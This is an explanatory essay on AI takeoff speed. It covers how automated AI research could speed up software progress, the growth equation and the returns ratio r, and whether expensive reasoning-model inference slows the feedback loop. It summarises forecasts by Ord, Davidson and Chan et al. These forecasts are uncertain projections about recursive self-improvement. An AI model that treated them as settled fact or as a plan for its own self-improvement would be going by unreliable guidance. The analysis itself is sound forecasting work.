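# Fast-then-slow AI takeoff: expensive inference, research speedups and diminishing returns

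## What takeoff speed means and how AI feeds into AI research

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at important work to far beyond it. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that beat people at all such work could therefore design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Part of that loop is now ordinary practice. AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

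People who accept this much still disagree about what comes next. Progress might barely speed up, because the strongest systems cost so much to run. It might keep accelerating. Or there might be a fast-then-slow takeoff, in which progress jumps well above its earlier pace once AI does much of the research, then slows as the easy improvements run out.

### What "slow" has meant

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the research group AI Impacts' summary, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But it is hard to tell when a takeoff starts and ends. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, gives the classic definition as the time from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence and calls both terms very slippery.

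Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that avoids both terms. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the test alongside the many rival definitions proposed since Good. Even a slow takeoff by this test would be very quick by ordinary standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, whereas the economist Robin Hanson put the world economy's doubling time in 2008 at about 15 years.

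Christiano used "slow" to mean gradual, but many readers took it to mean late or drawn out. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the term in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, and argues that a gradual takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sudden one, because moderately capable AI systems already speed up the work on their successors. In a sudden takeoff, nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

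Scott Alexander similarly argues that continuous progress can still be fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but steep. He was reviewing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten. In Davidson's forecast, which belonged to the "slow" school, AI still goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

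World output is also an awkward measure of progress in AI itself. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy in which AI drives one part but not the other. The AI part can accelerate for years while it is still too small to noticeably affect the total, so gradual technical progress shows up as a sudden jump in output. Conversely, on the fast view that Cotra describes, AI software could improve rapidly for months while batteries, materials and spacecraft barely improved.

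From here on, takeoff speed means the pace of software progress, not economic growth. Software progress is improvement in AI that comes from better algorithms, data, code and methods while hardware stays fixed. Chan and colleagues argue for considering it first because AI systems are rapidly getting better at software research, and because researchers can use a software improvement in further research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

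### Three paths after AI joins the research

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates several features of the transition that the words "fast" and "slow" conflate. One is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster progress becomes when AI takes over from people. Another is whether progress then accelerates. Progress could jump a lot without accelerating afterwards, or accelerate after only a small jump, so *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives each feature its own parameter.

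If takeoff is slow throughout, the research speedup (how many times faster software progress is with AI help than without it) stays modest or builds up over years. In one version Cotra describes, AI still improves AI at an increasing rate, but only once machines have also automated the physical work, including chip production. Cotra suspects that most sceptics of AI risk expect less than that, and think automated research might speed up progress a little or might only prevent a stagnation that would otherwise occur.

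On the accelerating path, each doubling of software takes less time than the last. If this continues with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers, it is called a software intelligence explosion. The explosion would eventually stop, because software cannot improve without limit on fixed hardware, but people disagree about how far it would get first.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of fast-then-slow progress in which AI has just automated all of AI research. On a very rough estimate that counts capability gains, software had been doubling about every three months. Automation cuts this to one month, but the returns to further research are too weak to hold that pace, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last: 41 days, then 55, 74 and 100. The first four doublings take about 200 days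 and make the software 16 times better, and by then the pace has fallen back to roughly what it was before automation. With much stronger returns, the doublings after the first month would instead take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

So a takeoff can fizzle and still be dramatic. Those first 200 days would come when AI already matched human researchers across the board. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), an analysis by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, lists bottlenecks on data, training compute, inference compute and experiments among the possible causes of a fizzle.

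### Training, inference and experiment compute

Training compute is the computing power used to create a model. Inference compute is used to run the model afterwards, whether it is answering a customer or working as an automated researcher. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, such as a new training method at small scale. The same chips can often do any of these jobs, so running automated researchers leaves less compute for experiments and for training the next model.

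A developer pays for a training run once, however much use the model then gets. The cost of inference comes back with every task. Suppose training costs F and each task costs c to run. Over N tasks, the average cost of a task is

F/N + c

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays constant. Even an enormous training bill becomes small per task if the model does enough work. But an automated researcher that is expensive to run costs as much on its millionth task as on its first, until somebody finds a cheaper way to run it. Inference efficiency is the amount of useful work of a given quality that a unit of inference compute yields, and much of the argument about takeoff depends on how quickly it rises.

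Training an AI takes far more compute than running a single copy, so many people expect a huge automated workforce to appear soon after the first automated researcher. Alexander quotes a calculation by Davidson in which a training run of 10^32 operations over four months uses about 10^25 operations per second. If the developer then gives a tenth of that capacity to AI researchers that each need 10^16 operations per second, about 100 million can run at once.

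That arithmetic assumes that one running copy does about as much research as one human researcher, and Eth and Davidson warn that early systems may fall well short. A system might need thousands of seconds of "thinking" to do what a human expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do only as much research as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this phase to be short because efficiency improves fast, but others base their case for a slow takeoff on it.

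### The feedback loop

Chan and colleagues describe the mechanism in two parts. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. One round goes like this:

1. Automated researchers, running on a given amount of inference compute, look for improvements to AI software.
2. They find some, and the developer builds them into a new system.
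3. The new system is cheaper to run, or more capable, or both, so the same compute now supplies more research.
4. The new system takes over the research.

The generation time is how long one round takes. When people do the research, step 3 is largely missing, because a better algorithm doesn't change the number of human researchers.

This loop does not necessarily accelerate progress, because each round also uses up some of the easier discoveries. Eth and Davidson illustrate both effects with a toy model in which every AI researcher writes one paper a month. Papers never make a researcher more productive, but enough of them halve the compute each researcher needs, so twice as many can run. The first halving takes two papers. Each later halving takes three times as many papers as the last in the "fizzle" version, and one and a half times as many in the "explosion" version.

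| Efficiency doubling | AI researchers at work | Fizzle: papers | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers | Explosion: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

In both versions, research gets harder and the workforce doubles with each doubling of efficiency. Progress slows down only if the difficulty more than doubles each time. If the number of papers needed exactly doubled, every doubling of efficiency would take two months.

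Taken literally, the explosion version of the model implies infinitely many doublings in the first eight months. The model would stop describing reality before then, but its users claim that it might describe a large stretch of progress first.

### The growth equation and what r means

The standard equation for all this comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out how recent work applies it to AI:

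dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of AI software, and **dA/dt** is how fast that level is rising. In the simplest reading, A doubles when the same compute can run twice as many copies of the same system. Eth and Davidson also count a gain in capability as a doubling if it helps research as much as twice the copies would.
- **L** is research labour, human or AI, at a given moment.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
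- **λ** (lambda) captures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. If it is 0.5, it takes four times the researchers to go twice as fast, since they repeat one another's work or wait for one another.
- **β** (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. The higher it is, the more each past improvement raises the cost of the next.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is what people usually have in mind when they speak of the pace of progress:

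(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With a fixed human team, L is constant, so the growth rate falls as A rises if β is above zero. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time the software level A doubles. Steady progress has needed a growing research workforce.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed amount of inference compute C. Let A measure inference efficiency. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers that C can support, so labour is simply L = C · A. Putting this into the equation gives

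(1/A) · dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Everything now hangs on the exponent λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, it falls. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The literature usually expresses the same condition as a ratio, the returns to research:

r = λ/β

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and holds a constant exponential rate if r is exactly 1. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, though A keeps rising. In the toy model, researchers never duplicate one another's work, so λ is 1. In the fizzle, each doubling takes three times the work of the last, so β is about 1.58 and r is about 0.63. In the explosion, β is about 0.58 and r is about 1.7.

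Researchers can estimate the ratio r from the period when humans do the research. Suppose the workforce grows at a steady percentage rate. For software to grow steadily too, the extra labour must exactly cancel the growing difficulty, which happens when software grows r times as fast as labour. This makes r the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson and colleagues estimate that r for AI software is around the dividing line of 1, possibly slightly higher.

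The derivation assumes that labour grows in proportion to A. For inference efficiency, this is nearly true by definition. It is less certain for training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a system to a given level, because improving it gives the developer better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues call it a potentially questionable assumption that the effective workforce grows in proportion in this case.

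The basic equation also leaves out experiment compute. Davidson and Houlden add it as a separate input and hold it constant. An exponent α between 0 and 1 then reduces the contribution of labour. The returns become r = λα/β, so an α of 0.5 halves r.

The value of r can also change. Davidson and Houlden lower it by a fixed amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can achieve. A takeoff can therefore begin with r above 1, accelerate for a while, and slow once r drops below 1, even if nothing external interrupts it.

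The symbol r means different things in different papers. Here it is always the ratio λ/β, while Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the whole exponent on A once AI supplies the labour. Both equal 1 when λ = β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values generally differ elsewhere. For example, with λ at 1, a β of 0.5 makes the ratio 2 and Ord's r 1.5, and a β of 2 makes the ratio 0.5 and Ord's r zero.

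## The view that expensive inference makes takeoff slow

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text, and many people expected the chips that trained a model to run a huge workforce of copies afterwards. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, an essay from 2023, works out how that workforce grows with the size of the model. Suppose a model has p parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes k·p operations, where k is a constant. Training takes about three times as many operations per token. If the developer trains on m tokens for each parameter, the whole run takes 3·k·m·p² operations. If the run lasts N seconds, the same chips can afterwards produce

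3·m·p / N

tokens per second. This grows with p, so the more expensive a model is to train, the more AI labour its developer can run on the day training ends. For a year-long run on a quarter of the world's AI computing power in 2023, the formula gives about 23 million tokens a second, or roughly 500,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. On this picture, huge numbers of mediocre AI thinkers would automate research before any single one of them matched a human expert.

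People who think expensive inference will make takeoff slow expect that the first systems good enough to do AI research will each need so much inference compute that only a few can run. They therefore don't expect these systems to provide a sudden supply of labour.

### Paying for ability with every task

The argument became common after September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute it used per question. Users could now pay for better answers from the same model, but each equal gain in accuracy multiplied the cost.

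Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out the consequences in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for that research group. At its strongest, the case for a slow takeoff goes like this:

1. New abilities come increasingly from longer reasoning, so the first AI able to do research will be a model that thinks at great length about every problem.
2. Its developer has a limited number of chips. If each task takes 100 times the inference compute, the developer can run only 1% as many copies.
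3. The first such systems may cost more than the people they could replace. Running them then brings in no profit to spend on more chips, and they add little to the research workforce.
4. The workforce grows only as fast as the cost of running it falls, so the feedback loop starts gradually.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Ord said that an AI on track to cost $1 an hour might cost $10,000 an hour instead. The example assumes that an AI with transformative effects needs two more jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more training compute. Ord doesn't show the arithmetic behind the factor of 10,000, but two rules of thumb from Ord's written work reproduce it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord treats 1,000 times the inference compute as worth 100 times the training compute, based on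 two earlier estimates, one of them from AI systems that play board games. Matching two jumps in training would therefore take a million times the inference compute. But a model trained with 10,000 times the compute would also be about 100 times larger, and so 100 times more expensive per token. Replacing the extra training with inference would therefore make the AI 10,000 times more expensive to run, rather than a million times.

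This matters more to a developer the more heavily it uses the model. If running the model already takes up most of the compute budget, ten times more training compute roughly triples the total, because the model gets about three times larger and so takes about three times more compute to run. Ten times more inference per task raises the total almost tenfold. An automated research workforce would be close to the heaviest possible use.

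OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, seemed to support the argument. In December 2024, at its highest setting, it cost about $3,000 to solve one puzzle from ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning problems. Ord said that a ten-year-old could solve the same puzzle in a couple of minutes. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from around that time, estimated that frontier models would cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected. It contrasted this with a well-known forecast by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, that whoever built the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each".

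*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* put a number on the shortfall. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024. If spending tripled every year, a leading developer would have about $15 million worth of compute an hour three years later. Suppose that an AI as good as a top expert costs ten times as much as the expert, whose time is worth $300 an hour, and that it works four hours for every hour the expert works. Then

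($15,000,000 / $300) / 10 × 4 = 20,000

so the whole budget buys the work of 20,000 experts. That would still be a very large research staff, but it is thousands of times smaller than Karnofsky's figure. The estimate is deliberately rough, and the factor of ten is an assumption.

The 2024 prices in these posts are out of date. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reported at the time that inference costs were already falling about tenfold a year. But the argument depends on each new level of ability being very expensive when it first appears, not on those particular prices.

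### How much of the gain came from longer reasoning

Developers turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This could improve the model's thinking, so that an answer of the same length is more often right. Or the model might learn to make good use of a longer chain of thought, which adds to the cost of every use.

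In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord separated the two by comparing Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model it was probably built on. He fitted a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and used it to estimate that model's score at the earlier model's answer length.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
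|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer answers took between 10 and 30 times as much compute. The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and Ord had to assume which model was the starting point. Still, longer answers account for most of the gain on all three tests.

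That left open whether much more reinforcement learning could eventually replace the long answers. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. In one, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score on AIME from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, which is half as steep a slope on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Later models fit this pattern. For example, o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score.

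Scaling up reinforcement learning had been cheap up to then because it started as a tiny share of the training bill. If it makes up 1% of the bill, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, appeared to have reached that point by July 2025. Ord estimated that a gain the size of a GPT generation would take a million times more reinforcement learning, which would use five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that longer inference was the main way left to turn more compute into more ability.

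The conclusion also relied on a second premise, that developers no longer gained much from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This view was common in 2025, after OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, though Ord acknowledged that others disputed it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt it. It reports that models appear to be getting exponentially better at problems they must solve without writing out any reasoning, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. This suggests that other parts of training still bring gains, though the trend may depend on larger models, which cost more per token. If the trend continues, models could use far fewer tokens on some tasks that once needed long reasoning, which would weaken the first step of the slow-takeoff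 case.

### Whether AI labour is getting dearer than human labour

An expensive model might still be good value if it does more. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* therefore divided the cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. It used a METR chart that plots time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) against money spent. At their most economical, the models cost from 40 cents (Grok 4) to $40 (o3) per hour of human work, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Each model cost far more near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half.

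Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord pointed out that if this continued, METR's trend would show when AI could first do a long task, but using AI for that task would become affordable only some time later. He called the evidence moderate because the correlation was weak, the chart covered few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models may have been several times too high.

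Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research disagreed about what the rising bills meant. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, he argued that longer tasks naturally take more tokens, just as they take a person more hours. A model that does an eight-hour job for eight times the price of a one-hour job has not become less competitive. The slow-takeoff case needs the cost to rise as a fraction of what a person would charge, and Greenblatt suspected that most progress during 2025 had not come from that. The post's charts use invented numbers to illustrate the distinction, so it doesn't settle what happened, but it does show that a rising bill per task is not enough for Ord's conclusion. A high price at release also doesn't last, since the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

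### Inference spent inside training

The extra inference discussed so far goes to answering users or doing research. A developer can also use it to produce training material for the next model. Ord's essay for Forethought treats this as a separate case because it could make takeoff faster.

The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of 2017. It used a neural network to estimate which moves were good and who would win from a given board position. A search program ran the network thousands of times per move to look ahead, which made the system play much better but took much more computation. In each round, the system played 25,000 games against itself using search, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had favoured. The improved network then made the next round's search stronger. Within 72 hours the system could beat the version that had defeated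 the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. After 40 days its rating with search was 5,185, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Training on the search's results had also made the network about as good as a human professional without any search, with a rating of 3,055.

With a language model, long reasoning would replace the search. The developer would let the model think at length, keep the good answers, and train a successor to produce them directly. This would shift the expense from each task to a one-off training cost.

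In a reply to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that o1's main purpose was to produce training data for its successors. Every problem o1 solved could become a training example for o3, once the developer had cut out the dead ends. If a model cost 1,000 times too much to deploy, the developer would have a reason to hold it back and keep training until a successor cost 100 times too much, then ten, then less than the old model did. The public would never see the expensive versions, only a capable and cheap system arriving all at once, so the high cost of those early versions would do little to slow takeoff.

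The method is harder to apply when a computer can't easily judge the results. Go has a definite winner, and a computer can check a program or a formal proof, but it is much harder to tell automatically whether an essay or a research plan is good. Ord also warned that the improvement might level off after a few rounds, each round might need a larger network, or the rounds might take too long.

### How far extra thinking can go

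In forum discussions soon after o1 appeared, some people argued that the tradeoff between training and inference compute was reassuring. If inference compute can replace training compute, GPT-4 with 100 times the inference compute should show roughly what GPT-5, trained with 100 times the compute, will be able to do. Developers would then first see a dangerous ability in an old, well-tested model that costs too much to run widely, whereas a large new training run can bring several unfamiliar abilities at once.

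The exchange rate is probably less favourable than that. Ord's essay for Forethought offers this rule of thumb:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pretraining + 0.7 × powers of ten of inference

By this rule, 100 times the inference is worth about 25 times the training, and matching 100 times the training takes roughly 700 times the inference. A developer could still afford that for a single test, since a model of GPT-4's size could write trillions of tokens on one question before the cost approached that of its training.

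A more basic objection is that extra thinking may stop helping. No amount of inference would let GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, solve AIME problems. One participant drew a comparison with people, arguing that if an expert solves a problem in a month and a weaker researcher has failed at it for 20 years, another 20 years probably won't help. Others replied that returns to inference are logarithmic, so doubling the time is a tiny step, and the fair comparison is with 100 or 1,000 times as long, which no person has ever had. Gwern sided with the sceptics, arguing that computers could examine more positions per second than a chess grandmaster in the 1960s, and would have mastered the game then if search alone were enough.

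Ord accepts that many methods of scaling inference level off, and told 80,000 Hours that developers can't simply increase inference at will. A model becomes incoherent when its chain of thought gets ten times longer, unless more reinforcement learning teaches it to stay on track. However, the amount of compute that models can use productively has risen quickly, and o3 made use of 10,000 times as much as o1-mini, the smallest of OpenAI's reasoning models at the time.

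If the gains from longer thinking do level off, the case for a slow takeoff is weaker. An old model could not then do expert-level research at any price. Only a better model could, and it might do so with short answers and be cheap from the start, much as people expected in 2023. Inference makes takeoff slow only if longer thinking brings the ability early but takes so much compute that it stays expensive.

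### Speed, and smoothness without delay

Models also write much faster than humans can think. In late 2024 a large model produced about 100 tokens a second around the clock. If a person thinks at about one token a second for eight hours a day, the model produces about 300 times as many tokens a day. Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, cost about $5 per million tokens, so an hour of thought at the human pace cost less than two cents. Such a model could use over 15,000 times as many tokens as an expert paid $300 an hour and still cost less.

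That comparison leaves out differences in the quality and price of tokens. A weak model's tokens may be useless on a hard research problem, however many it writes, and a stronger model's tokens cost more. The model can also lose its speed advantage. If it needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person and has to write them one after another, it takes more than three times as long as the person. In that case, it stays faster only on work that can be split among many copies.

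The argument also doesn't imply that the first capable system will arrive later. Longer reasoning probably brings the start of takeoff forward, because it gives developers abilities they would otherwise have to wait for a later model to get. Expensive inference does change the shape of takeoff. Ord describes the price of such an AI falling from $10,000 an hour to $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with new groups of users finding it worthwhile at each step. This is a smooth takeoff in the sense that Raemon prefers, but it might still take very little time.

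Whether takeoff is slow depends on how long inference stays expensive. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* calculates that if the number of expert-level AIs grew 50-fold a year, it would take a year to rise from 20,000 to a million, but suggests that the shortage might end in three months or less. By then the developer might also have a few much more capable systems that were still expensive to run. Ord is less sure that costs will keep falling. They must stop falling at some point, and nobody knows whether they will then be low enough for most uses. If they aren't, further progress would need a cheaper kind of AI, which the expensive systems might help to discover.

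## The view that research speedups overcome the cost

Making AI cheaper to run is a research problem that automated researchers would work on. Eth and Davidson therefore expect high running costs to matter only briefly. The first automated researchers' discoveries would make their successors cheaper or better, and progress could then keep accelerating.

### A jump, then perhaps an acceleration

Eth and Davidson estimate that human researchers double the efficiency of AI software about every six months, the midpoint between about eight months for training and four for running a model. Soon after AI could do all the research, it would supply orders of magnitude more research labour than people do. They guess that the doubling time would then drop to a month or two, though they call this speculation.

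Whether progress would keep accelerating from there depends on r. Their best guess from past progress is an r between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because compute would stay fixed during a software intelligence explosion. The jump soon fades if r is 0.5, but software could soon be doubling every few days if r is 2. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", but that nobody can be confident either way.

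The value of r must fall as software nears its limits, but Eth and Davidson see no reason why those limits should lie just above the level of the first automated researchers. Humans are probably just the first beings on Earth clever enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. Training the first automated researchers will also most likely take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for improvement. If that is right, the sooner AI takes over the research, the better the chance that r is still above 1 when it does.

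### Tenfold in 17 months

Chan and colleagues brought the argument to policymakers in September 2026. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are also authors, which shows that the idea has support inside the companies that are automating their own research. Eth and Davidson are authors too, so the paper is not independent of theirs.

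Chan and colleagues argue that extra labour should matter because progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked at a tenth of the speed. That is plausible, though having ten times as many researchers might speed up progress less than having a tenth as many would slow it. Chan and colleagues also point out that even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand an automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

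They then use the growth equation to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research, which makes r about 1.39. The exponent on A is

λ − β = 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39

so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the last. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double

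log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times

which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, since that is roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. The total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late:

| Doublings completed | Months since full automation | Software level | Pace of progress |
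|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 times the start | 1.3 times the start |
| 3 | 10.5 | 8 times | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 14.0 | 32 times | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 16.0 | 128 times | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 17.2 | 512 times | 11.4 times |

The calculation makes some large assumptions:

- AI does all of the research from the first day. The clock starts at full automation, not in 2026, and Chan and colleagues say there is no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.
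- r stays the same while software improves about 500-fold.
- Researchers never run short of data or of compute for experiments, and never have to wait for a long training run.
- A gain in training efficiency is worth as much as a proportional increase in the number of researchers.

With a λ of 1.40, twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress, as if they never repeated one another's work and even made one another more productive. Yet Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that hold research back. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but it doesn't determine how quickly. With the same r, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

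Like the explosion version of the toy model, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, before the end of the nineteenth month. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that chips can only run so fast. Economists have tested equations of this kind mainly on growth of a few percent a year.

However, the calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out the initial jump that Eth and Davidson expect, which makes the estimate slower than it could be. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, all nine would take less than four months.

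### What a high running cost changes

Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level AI researcher will cost about as much to run as current models do, in which case a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The 17-month calculation doesn't depend on this assumption, which someone who expects inference to be expensive would reject. The calculation starts at today's pace, so the automated researchers only have to supply about as much labour as the people who set that pace. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so systems too costly to run in the millions could still be enough.

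In the growth equation, a higher running cost reduces the labour a developer starts with but doesn't change the exponent λ − β. If the first systems supplied much less labour than the human staff, people would still do most of the research, and the feedback loop would hardly begin until the cost fell. On this view, expensive inference can delay the acceleration, but only an r below 1 or some other bottleneck can prevent it.

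Davidson had considered the problem a year before o1 came out. In a September 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson gave an example in which the chips used for training could afterwards run 40 million steps of computation a second, each producing about one token. If the AI needed 1,000 steps to match one second of an expert's thought, the chips could still do the work of 40,000 experts. Only hundreds of people were advancing the leading companies' best systems at the time. Davidson added that AI would at some point match an expert in only a few steps, and that the full argument from abundant labour would apply from then on.

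The numbers in the first reply are only illustrative. The second reply doesn't depend on them, but even if it is right, there may be a delay. The length of the delay depends on how fast inference gets cheaper.

### Slow at first, then fast

The cost might also fall all at once. In the LessWrong discussions that followed o1, one commenter described a fast takeoff that begins with very expensive AI. A developer has the best model of the current kind reason at great length, whatever the cost. The model helps discover a new kind of AI that is several orders of magnitude more efficient, and rounds of self-improvement then go much faster.

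The case for a slow takeoff correctly describes the start of this scenario, when too few automated researchers can run to speed up progress much. But those few might help with one important discovery without replacing the whole research staff. If the discovery is a design that needs a thousandth of the compute to run, the same chips can then support 1,000 times as many researchers. So a long period of expensive AI wouldn't be good evidence that the rest of takeoff will be slow.

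A much more efficient design is at least physically possible, since human brains learn to do research without a data centre. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, emphasises this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). The instructions for building a brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to the design of their brains. Byrnes infers that human intelligence relies on a fairly simple method of learning, which nobody has yet found and which today's language models lack.

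Byrnes guesses that the resulting AI might need only one consumer gaming chip, both to train from scratch and to think as well and as fast as a person. He also guesses that turning a version that seems irrelevant into superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that extrapolates from current models, the same step takes millions of person-years.

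But Byrnes disagrees with the LessWrong commenter about who will find the new design. He expects human researchers to discover it, with language models helping as earlier research software did. The essay therefore supports the idea that a much cheaper kind of AI is possible, but not the idea that expensive AI researchers will discover it.

### How much of this is conjecture

The brain is better evidence that AI could learn more efficiently than that it could run more efficiently. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion estimated that sixteen chips running a large language model draw about 24 kilowatts and serve about 100 copies at a time, each writing about 300 times as fast as a person thinks. That is slightly under one watt for thought at a human pace, compared with about 20 watts for a brain.

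By this measure the model is already more efficient than the brain, although its tokens may be worth much less. If it needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person to get the same result, it uses about 800 watts, or 40 times as much power as the brain. A 40-fold reduction would be very useful, but it is well short of the several orders of magnitude that the commenter imagined.

It is also unclear how hard the new design would be to find. One objection is that somebody would have found it already if it existed, given how much the industry spends on research. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheeled suitcases did, and compares the missing design to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that mathematicians had long failed to prove. AI systems have since solved other mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades, which makes it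 easier to believe they could find an idea people have missed. But a computer can check a proof, whereas a new AI design has to be tested in experiments, some of which may be large.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly outperforms earlier designs when developers train it with a lot of compute, but Chan and colleagues note that its advantage is relatively small at low compute. An automated researcher that tested a similar breakthrough only at small scale might reject it.

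Recent progress hasn't come mainly from such breakthroughs, either. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a comparison of the training data and model designs that developers used between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, and most of the gain in data came from improved filtering and AI-generated text. Automated researchers could work on both straight away, which supports the ordinary case for a research speedup but doesn't show that a radically cheaper kind of AI is close.

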